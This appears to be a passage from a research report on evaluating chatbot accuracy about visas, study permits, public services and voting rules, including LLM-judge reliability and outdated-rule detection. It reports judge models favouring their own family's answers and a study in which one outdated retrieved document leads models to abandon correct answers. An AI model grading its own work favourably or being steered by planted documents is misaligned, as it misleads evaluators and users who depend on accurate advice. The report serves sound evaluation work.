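The reply can even omit the proof of funds and get full marks for recall, because the formula counts supported claims in the reply, not the reference facts covered. Suppose the splitting step turns "a valid passport" into two claims, that the student needs a passport and that it must be valid. The reply now has six supported claims and a recall of 1.00. A reply that stated one correct fact six times would also score 1.00 on every measure, so the formula alone does not penalise redundancy, although Majithia and colleagues write that F1@K does. Their reviewers rarely saw overlapping claims, so plain repetition is a minor worry compared with fine splitting. The automatic splitter typically produced two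 or three more items than a person would, and the tested models made, on average, about 5 to 17 more claims than the reference contained.

Precision can understate an answer's accuracy because a true statement from another government page counts as unsupported if the reference answer doesn't include it. A precision of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that half the claims are false.

### Weighting by consequence

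An obvious fix is to give each reference fact a weight and calculate recall as the weight of the facts covered divided by the total weight. In the study-permit example, if proof of funds has a weight of 5 and the other facts have 1 each, the total is 10. An answer that omits the police certificate then has a recall of 0.90, and one that omits proof of funds has a recall of 0.50. With precision still at 0.50, their F1 scores are 0.64 and 0.50. Unsupported claims could be weighted too, so that asking for a needless photocopy would barely lower the score, while a false "no visa required" would lower it a lot.

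HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, provides a precedent. It has 48,562 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight that the judge can't see, and an answer loses points for meeting some of them (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*).

The weight of 5 above is arbitrary. For visas, the weights could reasonably depend on how easily the applicant can undo the mistake. Testers could publish their weights and show whether the ranking of models stays the same under other weights. More simply, they could fail any answer that lacks a critical condition, as Daitx and Amar do for the passport. For a yes-or-no question before a flight, that seems closer to what the traveller cares about than any average.

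### How judges err

LLM judges are often too lenient. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check facts against Wikipedia, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes this as a common bias in which models recognise correct answers better than incorrect ones. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compares how four LLM judges and clinicians assessed whether answers showed appropriate uncertainty on 50 items. All four judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician, though the difference was weaker against the most lenient clinician.

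The best counterexample is *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes. In 10.8% of cases the judge failed an answer that people had accepted, and in only 0.9% it passed one that they had rejected. It tended to fail answers that were consistent with the law but not specific enough. The judge's standard may be better for visa advice, as the Puerto Rico case suggests.

AI judges can also favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge each other's answers, 9,312 times in all. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how much support the same answers received from judges inside and outside the family. Judges from the same family gave more support in all four families, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may explain much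 of this, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token for token.

AI judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are clear. Pombal and colleagues used tasks where a program can verify every criterion, such as an instruction to write without commas, and most judges were still more likely to pass their own failed answers than those of unrelated models. Using a panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. *Play Favorites* (2025) finds the bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not in Llama 3 8B, which marked its own answers down.

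Majithia and colleagues used a related model, Llama 3.1 8B, to split and verify the claims. They also tested this model, and they warn that its score may be too high as a result. They give less attention to a second overlap, between the Qwen model that generated the reference answers and another Qwen model that they tested.

A judge model can misgrade an answer because the reference is wrong or because it ignores a correct reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and told judge models to grade by the new reference. When the replacements were plausible, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell by 8 to 22 points, depending on the question set, because it often relied on its memory and marked answers wrong even though they matched the reference. Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. GPT-5 lost at most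 1.3 points on the same replacements.

If a rule changes after the judge model's training cutoff, the judge may still reject a correct answer, such as a new, higher fee, even when the tester has updated the reference. Replacing the judge with a newer model helps, but it makes this year's scores hard to compare with last year's.

### Measuring agreement with people

Testers check a judge by having people grade some of the same answers. The simplest measure is the percentage of matching verdicts, which can be very misleading. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are right, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect human grader 90% of the time and never finds an error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

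kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each grader uses each label. It is 0.90 for the judge that passes everything, so that judge's kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. In the statute test, the judge and the human graders agreed on 88.3% of answers, a kappa of about 0.74. Two people who graded the outputs independently reached 0.88.

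Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The reported kappa is probably lower partly because they leave ties out of the raw figure.

Even a proper kappa depends on which people the judge has to match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) mentions one judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) did find some good judges. People agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, and 27 of 54 LLM judges reached its top tier. Majithia and colleagues report strong alignment between their pipeline and human labels on a sample of 100 outputs, but they give no kappa.

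Agreement on the total score is even weaker evidence that a checker judges individual facts correctly. Min and colleagues' best automatic checkers came within two points of the human FActScore for each of three systems. But a checker that decided every fact by coin toss would have come within about eight points for two of them. Its individual verdicts would be useless, but its total would look tolerable because wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out.

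### Going back to the official page

In a source-verified audit, a person checks each contested claim against an official page and disregards any model's assessment of it. This is the only method here that directly tests factual accuracy. The nearest well-documented example is the human evaluation in FActScore, which checked biographies against Wikipedia rather than a government site. It cost $4 per biography, and pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that three were annotators' mistakes and one came from an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

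An audit limited to contested claims misses any false claim that a lenient judge passes, because nobody contests it. It therefore makes sense to check all the claims the judge failed, where gaps in the reference cause most of the false alarms, and a random sample of those it passed. The auditor also needs a checklist for omissions, since they leave no claim to contest. The audit should record the date the auditor read the page.

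### How many questions are enough?

A test uses a sample of the questions people might ask, so its result has a margin of error. For an accuracy of p measured on n independent questions, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). The table applies this formula to a chatbot that answered 80% of questions correctly. The last column gives the highest plausible rate of dangerous errors when a test found none, which is about 3 ÷ n.

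| Questions | 95% interval around 80% | Dangerous errors still possible after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69% to 91% | about 6% |
| 100 | 72% to 88% | about 3% |
| 500 | 76.5% to 83.5% | about 0.6% |

A 50-question test can identify a very bad chatbot but is too small to rank two decent ones. Even with 100 questions each, two chatbots scoring near 80% would have to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Giving both the same questions usually reduces the difference needed, because neither gets an easier set.

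The effective sample size of a test is the number of independent questions in it. Ten claims from one reply are not ten independent tests, because one misreading of the question may make all of them wrong. Nine questions written from the same government page are not fully independent either.

A larger sample also does not correct a judge's bias. In the statute test, people accepted 72% of the answers and the judge accepted 62%, and asking 50,000 questions would not remove that ten-point gap.

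## How often are models wrong when they answer from memory?

A model answers from memory when it has only its weights and the question. How often it is wrong varies widely between tests. On questions about British public services, 11 models had average scores between 0.75 and 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer. On French work permits, the better of two models chose the right permit type for only half the applicants. The one study that deals directly with admissions and scholarships describes in words how models did from memory, but gives no error rate.

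### Eleven models on British public services

CitizenQuery-UK, the question set that Majithia and colleagues generated from the British government's website, is the largest of these tests. Its 22,066 questions span 16 subject areas, and most are about how to go through a procedure. The team tested seven models on the first public part of the set (7,355 questions) and four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500. None of the models had web search.

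The table gives the F1@K scores and the average excess length, measured in claims. The last column comes from a second run, where the instructions included three sample questions and answers to show the models what kind of reply the team wanted.

| Model | Mean F1@K | Median | Standard deviation | Excess length | Mean with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | +16.6 | 0.86 |
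| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | +6.7 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | +8.4 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | +6.6 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | +5.4 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | +14.2 | 0.82 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | +14.0 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | +11.8 | 0.75 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | +7.5 | 0.80 |
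| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | +8.4 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | +5.7 | 0.80 |

The means are a poor guide to how often an answer fails badly. ChatGPT o3 had the highest median, 0.96, but a mean of only 0.81. Its standard deviation was 0.33 and no score can exceed 1, so at least a tenth of its answers must have scored below 0.5. Claude Haiku's typical answer scored a little lower, but its scores varied much less. For someone who asks one question about one application, the risk of a very low-scoring answer probably matters more than the median.

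All four ChatGPT models have almost the same wide spread, although they differ in age and design. That may reflect how the team sampled or ran this group, rather than a coincidence in how often the models fail. With 500 questions each, their means have a margin of error of about 0.03, so the differences among the four are too small to rank them.

The models hardly ever declined to answer. The refusal rate was below 1% for ten models and 1.4% for Kimi K2, and the classifier probably mislabelled some ordinary answers as refusals.

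Majithia and colleagues write that average scores fell when they added the examples, but the drop was only 0.003 across the 11 models, with six scores falling and five rising. Some models' scores changed more. Kimi K2 gained 0.05, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B each lost about 0.04.

Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes some of the wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which would send a family to court unnecessarily. GPT-OSS 20B was wrong about who can claim Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people who bring up a child whose parents have died. It answered that only the guardian of a child who has died could claim, and that anyone receiving other benefits for the child could not. Guardians who receive those benefits would not apply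 if they believed this.

### Are the scores too high?

Claude Haiku's F1@K score of 0.87 is hard to explain if the scoring worked as intended. F1@K is supposed to penalise surplus claims, and Haiku's answers contained on average 16.6 more claims than the reference had facts.

The reference answers average 499 characters, or roughly 80 words. If one of them contains ten facts, Claude's answer makes about 27 claims. If each fact supports one claim, at most ten of the 27 can pass. Precision is then at most 0.38, and F1@K is at most 0.55 even with perfect recall. To reach 0.87 in this way, the reference would need about 57 facts, or one for every nine characters.

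The judge must therefore have accepted many more claims than there were facts in the references. Even with recall at its maximum of 1, a score of 0.87 requires a precision of 0.77, which in this example means that the judge counted about 21 claims as supported by ten facts. These figures are averages, but a few very long replies that raised the average length without lowering most scores can't explain much of the gap, because three-quarters of Claude's answers scored above 0.82 and the team capped every reply at 1,024 tokens.

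Repetition is probably part of the explanation. Majithia and colleagues noticed that very long replies, such as Claude's, contained tables and "repeated or loosely related information". An answer that gives a correct deadline in a paragraph and again in a table may be credited with two correct claims for one fact, which inflates the score without misleading the reader.

The judge should, however, have failed loosely related information. It had to decide whether a short list of facts supported each claim. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (also called weights) and is small by current standards. A small model may well pass a claim because it is on topic or resembles something in the model's training data.

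We can't tell from the published averages how much of the surplus comes from repetition and how much from leniency. One simple check would be to pair each answer with the reference for a different question on the same subject. Few claims should pass, and a high pass rate would mean that the judge was accepting claims because they were on topic.

In the run with examples, the score moved in the same direction as the number of claims for nine of the 11 models, which also suggests that longer answers score better. Majithia and colleagues conclude that shorter answers contain less information that the government's website supports. That may be true, but the recall formula rewards repeated facts, so it would produce a similar pattern by itself. The Open Data Institute, the London organisation behind the study, goes further in its summary, writing that models sometimes get more things wrong when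 they say less. A lower F1@K doesn't establish that, because an answer can lose points for leaving out facts even if everything it says is true.

ODI also concludes that small models "can do the job" as well as big ones. But a lenient judge narrows the gaps between models' scores, so this would look true even if it weren't. Llama 3.1 8B's score is suspicious because the model graded its own answers and came within 0.01 of a model from the same family with almost nine times as many parameters.

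The test is still useful because it shows that the same model can answer one question almost perfectly and the next very poorly. But 0.87 does not mean "13% wrong". The true share of misleading answers could be lower, because a true statement missing from the reference probably counts against a model, or higher, because a lenient judge accepts false ones.

### Immigration rules are harder

The French permit test gives lower figures that are easier to interpret. Abtout and colleagues asked two Qwen models which permit each of 52 invented applicants needed. Without any legal texts, the 27-billion-parameter model chose the right type of permit for 50% of applicants and the 9-billion-parameter model for 31%. They got every part of the permit description right for 25% and 10% of applicants, respectively.

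With only 52 applicants, the 50% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Even the upper end of that range is far below what the British scores might suggest. The grading is surely one reason, because an answer that names the wrong permit can still contain many true sentences about French immigration. A claim-by-claim score would give credit for those sentences, but Abtout and colleagues give none, and neither would the office that receives the application.

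Both Qwen models are small, so larger ones might do better. The topic within immigration law seems to matter too. In Shportun's test on U.S. rules, an 8-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning had an average score more than four times as high on travel documents as on family-based immigration, though these topics had only six and eight questions, respectively.

### The study closest to the subject

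Daitx and Amar tested 14 models for ApplyBoard on questions about visas, admissions and scholarships. They measured accuracy in two ways, only one of which tests memory.

For the first measure, called factual correctness, the model gets no documents. An LLM judge checks whether the answer covers the essential points and stays on topic, so the score partly reflects focus.

In the second, answer accuracy, Daitx and Amar supply their reference documents along with the question. They use it for rules that change or differ between countries, such as how much money a student must show. A failure here means the model misread the documents or went beyond them. This is a different fault from not having the rule in its weights, so the two kinds of result should not be mixed.

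The paper discusses both sets of accuracy results but gives no numbers in the text. It places GPT-5 and OpenAI's o4-mini in the top group. It reports that "thinking" modes, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, had mixed effects. Without documents, the extra steps helped on questions that actually spanned several subjects, but they led some models to add irrelevant material or leave a required item out of a long plan. The paper sets out to show what fractions of the errors came from incompleteness and from hallucination, but it doesn't give those fractions.

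Its published numbers all come from the hallucination tests. Two of the three measures there compare the answer with supplied references, and the third, relevance, doesn't measure truth at all. The ranking of the models changes completely from one measure to another:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best faithfulness score, 0.84, but one of the lowest for relevance.
- GPT-OSS 20B had the worst faithfulness, 0.51, and shared first place for relevance with 0.75.
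- Claude Sonnet 4 was the other model in first place for relevance, and had the worst score on ANAH v2, the measure of unsupported or contradictory statements.
- GPT-5 in thinking mode shared the best ANAH v2 score, 0.13, but was third from last for faithfulness with 0.60.

Ranking the models by relevance gives a different order, which is unsurprising because an answer can be on topic and false. The disagreement between faithfulness and ANAH v2 is more troubling. Both should depend on the amount of unsupported material, so models with high faithfulness should have low ANAH v2 scores, but the correlation across the 14 models is only about −0.1, which is practically zero. Either at least one of the two measures something else, or the test was too small to give stable results.

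Some evidence suggests the test was small. Daitx and Amar don't give the number of questions, but the 14 models share just six ANAH v2 scores, each a multiple of 1/31 after rounding. About 31 yes-or-no verdicts per model would produce this pattern. This is an inference, and it doesn't fit well with the paper's description of ANAH v2 as grading small units of each answer. If the inference is right, a score of 0.23 has a margin of error of about 0.15, and even the gap between the best and worst models is barely larger than chance could explain.

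Nobody outside ApplyBoard can settle this, because the questions are private. Daitx and Amar both work for the company, which makes its money from student recruitment. They don't compare the models with any ApplyBoard product, so they have no obvious reason to favour one model over another. But ApplyBoard advises students itself, so a finding that general chatbots need safeguards before they do the same suits the company. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. The study's most lasting contribution is its description of how answers fail, especially by adding plausible requirements that no source contains.

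### When the model can search but may not

Many people now ask through apps that can search the web, so the error rates they encounter may differ from those measured when models answer from memory. But models don't always search when they can. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, gave ten models a search tool and 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government services in Canada, the United States and Australia. DeepSeek V3.2 used the tool on 99.8% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash on 13.5%.

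Gemini 3 Flash therefore answered most of the test from memory, and got 62.4% of all the questions right. Its error rate on the questions it answered without searching was between 28% (if none of its searches led to a correct answer) and 43% (if all of them did). The model chose when to search, so the questions it answered from memory may have been the easier ones.

Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model had to select all the correct options and no others. Five people who answered 150 of the questions under the same rule, with a search engine and unlimited time, averaged 92.7%, so the questions were answerable. The best of the ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3% on the full set of questions.

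Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest mean on CitizenQuery-UK, came last here with 45.5%. The tests differ in country, format and access to search, any of which might help explain the drop. The drop is still a good reason not to treat either score as a general measure of how well the model handles official rules.

Liu and colleagues also found that average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones. They suspect that training data contain less text from local authorities. If so, models would probably also be less accurate about a single university's entry requirements or a small scholarship's conditions, though the test has no category for education.

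### Voting rules as a recent parallel

No public test seems to cover how models from late 2026 answer questions about visas, admissions or student aid. The closest recent evidence is about voting in the United States, where people also ask about eligibility, documents and deadlines, and the rules vary by place.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots and AI search services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's search suggestions, so the wording was closer to real use than in the machine-written question sets. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required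 step.

Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic responded that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the website.

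The services supplied about ten citations per answer over the whole project, so they were plainly drawing on the web rather than answering from memory. That makes the result more worrying for visa advice, because access to current pages did not prevent outdated answers. The services may do worse on scholarship conditions, which attract far less public scrutiny than elections.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a second voting test, run by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. In June 2026, the institute's researchers asked six models, all with web search enabled, 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. People wrote the reference answers from official sources. A language model flagged possible problems in the replies, and analysts then graded every reply by hand. GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the English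 questions accurately and completely, while Meta's Muse Spark did so for 61% and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

They then asked the same questions in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers across the six models fell from 71% to 55%, and all six did worse. The Spanish answers were more often right on the main point but missing an exception or detail that the voter needed. Advice to international students may have the same problem, since many of them will ask in a language other than English. CitizenQuery-UK covers only English.

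### Why there is no average error rate

A single figure combining these results, such as "chatbots are wrong a quarter of the time", would mean very little because the error rate depends on what the tester counts as an error. In the June voting test, the same 900 English answers give three reasonable error rates: 6% if only inaccurate answers count, 12% if outdated answers also count, and 29% if incomplete or unclear answers are added.

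Gardner's 13.9% is close to the 12%, and both include inaccurate and outdated answers but not simple omissions. The 50% from the French permit test is the share of applicants for whom the model picked the wrong permit. F1@K doesn't count wrong answers, and a higher score is better, so averaging it with these error rates would be meaningless.

Even with one definition, an average would depend on the mix of questions. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and legal disputes, and they warn against treating their results as typical of the whole country. A visa test could produce almost any figure by including more Spanish tourists with simple trips or more Algerians who come under a separate treaty. To get a meaningful average, testers would need to know how often students ask each kind of question, and nobody seems to have published that.

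## How do answers go out of date, and how can that be caught?

An old rule can get into a chatbot's answer, or distort the score that the answer receives, in four ways:

- The training data are old: the model learned the rule before it changed. The developer can train it further, or whoever runs the chatbot can supply the current text with each question.
- The knowledge base is old: the model answers from a stored document that nobody has replaced. A newer model would read the same document, so the operator has to replace it.
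- The official website is late or wrong. Only the authority can correct it, and copying the page more often just copies the mistake.
- A test's reference answers are old: the rule has changed since somebody wrote them. The chatbot may be right, and adjusting it to match the test would make it worse.

### One requirement, four amounts

Applicants for a Canadian study permit must show that they can pay for their first year's tuition, their travel and their living costs. Outside Quebec, which sets its own amount, the amount required for a single applicant's living costs has changed three times since the end of 2023.

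Canada's financial support requirement for international students rose from C$10,000 to C$20,635 on 1 January 2024, according to *Program delivery update* (2024), a staff notice from the country's immigration department, IRCC. IRCC's *Program delivery update* (2025) applies new amounts to applications received from 1 September 2025. CIC News' *Canada to increase financial support requirements for international students* (2025) puts the new amount for one person at C$22,895. The Government of Canada's *Proof of financial support* page lists C$23,448 for anyone applying on or after 1 September 2026.

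For each training cutoff, the table shows the newest amount a model could have learned and how far short a student who relied on that amount in December 2026 would be.

| Amount | In force | Training cutoff | Shortfall in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C$10,000 | until 31 December 2023 | before 7 December 2023, when the minister announced the rise | C$13,448 |
| C$20,635 | 1 January 2024 to 31 August 2025 | December 2023 to about July 2025 | C$2,813 |
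| C$22,895 | 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026 | about July 2025 to late August 2026 | C$553 |
| C$23,448 | since 1 September 2026 | after 28 August 2026 | none |

Canada's financial requirement for international students is the best example, because a model may have been trained on the new amount, C$20,635, and still give the old one, C$10,000. Before the increase, the requirement had not changed since the early 2000s, according to IRCC's *COW* (2025), a briefing on international students. About two decades of web pages could therefore repeat the old amount, and it may well appear far more often than the new one in the training data of a model trained in 2024.

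A model can also apply a new rule too early. One that had learned in July 2025 of the coming rise might have told a student applying that August to show C$22,895, when C$20,635 was enough. Under a faster application route, the department also continued to apply the old C$10,000 requirement to applications it had received before 2024. The correct answer depends on the date of the application, which people often leave out of the question.

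### A wrong date on the official page

The government's page gives the wrong start date for one of the amounts. It applies C$22,895 to applications from 1 January 2025, but the department's notice gives 1 September 2025, and the department's June 2025 briefing still lists C$20,635 as the requirement. CIC News also reported that C$20,635 would remain in force until September.

The mistake on the official page doesn't affect anyone applying now. But a student who applied in March 2025 with C$21,000 for living costs might later ask a chatbot whether that was enough. It was enough, but a chatbot that read the page correctly would answer that it wasn't. The chatbot's operator can't correct the page, but can compare it with other official pages and have a person investigate when they differ.

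Official pages on the same rule also change at different times. In *Canada hikes funds needed by study permit applicants*, Minks (2026) reports that Canada's immigration department updated its main page on 28 August 2026, four days before the new minimum amount applied. The staff notice about the previous rise is dated 25 November 2025, almost three months after that rise took effect. An AI adviser whose operator checked only the staff notices would have given students the old amount for most of that autumn.

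### The college president who had left

In March 2026, the partner newsrooms The Markup and CalMatters reported on their tests of chatbots at California's community colleges. According to The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems*, East Los Angeles College's chatbot named Alberto Román as the current president, although he had left that job the year before to run the college district. The chatbot also gave the wrong days and hours for the financial aid office.

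The chatbot drew on a library of frequently asked questions that staff maintained by hand and reviewed at least once or twice a year. If facts change at random times, an outdated entry stays wrong for an average of three months when reviews happen every six months, and six months when they happen yearly. That delay may be tolerable for the name of a president, but a student could miss a financial aid deadline in that time.

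Santa Monica College's chatbot answered most questions better. It uses ChatGPT to generate answers from the college's website, which staff regularly update. At first, it did not mention the campus wellness centre when asked about mental health counselling, but it now does.

Spending doesn't seem to explain the difference. Santa Monica pays $57,000 a year. The Los Angeles district's contracts total about $3.8 million from 2021 to 2029, or roughly $50,000 a year for each of its nine colleges.

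The article doesn't report how many questions the journalists asked or how they chose them, so readers can't calculate an error rate from it. It also can't show how much of Santa Monica's advantage came from the maintained website and how much from the newer software. Some failures were unrelated to outdated information. For example, Fresno City College's chatbot gave the right answer about free food on campus only when the question contained a typo.

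The Los Angeles district planned to move to a system that reads college and external websites. This would remove the question library as a source of old answers, but the websites would then have to be kept up to date. One student at East Los Angeles College told the reporters that some of the college's web pages didn't work.

### What one outdated passage does

Retrieval can supply a rule that changed after the model's training cutoff, but it can also supply an outdated one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from outdated passages, using questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. They told each model the current date and the date of every passage, and instructed it to prefer the most current information.

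When Llama 3.1 70B received one passage with the current answer and three irrelevant passages, it answered 92.7% of questions correctly and 4.6% wrongly, and expressed uncertainty on the rest. Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one reduced correct answers to 80.8% and raised wrong answers to 14.6%. With the same change, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 76.2% correct to 53.7%.

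Changing the order of the passages did not reliably solve the problem, because Llama 70B did better with the newest passage first, while Qwen did much better with the oldest first. Making the search engine favour recent documents reduced the share of questions with outdated documents in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with current ones from 87% to 70%.

Sometimes a search finds only the old page. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policies. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then gave it a single outdated document. This led a small Llama model to get 30% of the medical questions wrong, and a small Qwen model 37%.

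When the instructions also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, these rates rose to 66% and 75%. Operators often give retrieval systems much the same instruction to stop them from inventing things. GPT-5.5, a newer model, also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after it received an outdated document.

Ahmed and colleagues found that a date alone is a weak clue that guidance is out of date. For each of 50 rules, they showed models the same old guidance twice, once with an evaluation date before the rule changed and once with a date after it. With dates alone, the two largest models switched to the new answer in only six and seven cases. When the text stated when the guidance stopped applying, they switched in at least 47. The smaller models improved much less. The documents were only about a line long, and real pages may contain more clues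 that they are old.

In a knowledge base, the label "applies until 31 August 2026" is more useful than "published in July 2025". The Canadian page already gives the dates between which its previous amounts applied, though one date is wrong.

### Choosing the right version

A retrieval system can also use these dates to search only for rules in force on the relevant day, before it passes any text to the model. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair tested this on German statutes in *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), using a database that records when each version of a statute applied. Their program took the date from the question and discarded every version not in force then.

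On 115 questions about amendments made after November 2024, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome from memory in 40% and 24% of cases. With ordinary web search, the scores were 47% and 63%, and with the date filter and retrieval they were 83% to 87%. The memory scores may be a little too low, because the models were instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided, and in that run there were none.

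By contrast, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *TimelyRAG* that a strict date filter made search results worse. They had a language model write 12,000 questions in Korean about invented rules that had been amended, a quarter of them university regulations. They scored each search method from 0 to 1 on how high it ranked the right version. Removing versions with incompatible dates lowered the score of an ordinary keyword search from 0.21 to 0.17, while filtering with perfect information about the dates raised it to 0.33.

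The quality of the dates probably explains much of the disagreement. Prior and colleagues had recorded dates for every version, whereas a filter that misreads a date discards the correct rule. Nam and colleagues' own method ranks a version lower the further its period is from the date in question, instead of discarding it, and scored 0.28. With this method, a keyword search on the university questions still placed a correct document in the top ten only 34% of the time, up from 32% without it.

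### Telling an old answer from an invented one

A test with one reference answer marks C$22,895 and C$18,000 equally wrong for a student applying today. To tell whether either amount is outdated, testers need a dated list of every version of the rule, with an official source for each. They compare the answer first with the version in force on the application date, then with the other versions, and finally with the amounts for other kinds of applicant.

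For a single applicant outside Quebec in December 2026, this would give:

| Answer | What it matches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| C$23,448 | the current amount | correct |
| C$22,895 | the amount until 31 August 2026 | outdated |
| C$10,000 | the amount until the end of 2023 | outdated |
| C$29,192 | the current amount for two people | misapplied |
| C$18,000 | no version | probably invented |

Asking each question with and without documents helps locate the source of an outdated answer. If the model gives C$10,000 from memory but C$23,448 with the documents, retrieval is correcting the training data. If it gives C$22,895 with the documents, the tester should check the retrieved passage. It may be old, or the model may have taken the wrong row from a current page.

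Yes-or-no questions are poor at catching outdated answers, because a model can reach the right conclusion from the wrong version of a rule. Prior and colleagues scored the conclusion and the version separately. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 got full marks for the conclusion on 40% of the questions about recent amendments, but for applying the right version on only 14%. "How much money must I show?" is therefore a better question than "Is C$21,000 enough?"

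An LLM judge can do much of the sorting. Ahmed and colleagues' judge labelled each answer as timely, superseded or unclear, and matched the final human labels on 185 of 200 answers. It was weakest on unclear answers, labelling eight of 31 as timely. An answer that quotes both the old and the new amount might be mislabelled this way.

A model's confidence is little help in catching outdated answers. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods based on a model's output failed to identify them, because outdated and invented answers arise in almost the same way inside the model. A simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity did find a signal that a fact had changed since training. But it was tested on facts from Wikidata, a general database, and the paper leaves legislation for future work. Operators who can reach a model only through a company's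 website also can't use the classifier, because they can't read the model's internal activity.

### When the checker trusts an incomplete list

An operator might also give an LLM judge a list of which documents have replaced which, and ask it to catch answers that cite an old one. This can backfire if the list has gaps. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested four judges on internet technical standards, whose publisher records every replacement. The judges saw the dates and summaries of the old and new documents. For 24 replaced documents, they removed the replacement from the list, so the old document appeared to be in force.

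| Judge | Old citations caught without the list | Caught with the incomplete list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Changing the entry to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not help. When warned that the list might be incomplete, all the judges except Gemma again caught most of the cases they had started missing. The warning also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

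A simple program can look up listed replacements without error, so it seems sensible to leave the list to the program and show the judge only the documents. This gives the judge a chance to catch what is missing from the list, though it will also produce some false alarms for a person to check.

### Keeping the test current

The reference answers in tests also go out of date, as Majithia and colleagues expected theirs to. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked five popular tests of general knowledge in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the questions whose answers can change had an outdated reference answer. These figures are approximate because the automatic search for current answers was right only about 90% of the time.

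Depending on the model and the test, between 8% and 24% of the answers to these questions were up to date but marked wrong. An old test can therefore rank a model with more current answers below a worse one. The problem could be large for immigration, since Shportun marked nearly half of the ImmigrationQA training examples as time-sensitive.

A program can find the parts of a test that need updating, so testers don't have to rewrite the whole test whenever something changes. Ouyang and colleagues compare each month's copy of Wikipedia with the previous one, sentence by sentence. A small model discards changes that affect only the wording, and a larger one writes a question about each remaining change, with the new answer and the old one. If the fact changes again, the program keeps the question, makes the newest answer the reference, and marks the earlier ones as outdated. This automatically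 builds the list of answers with dates that a tester needs to tell old answers from invented ones.

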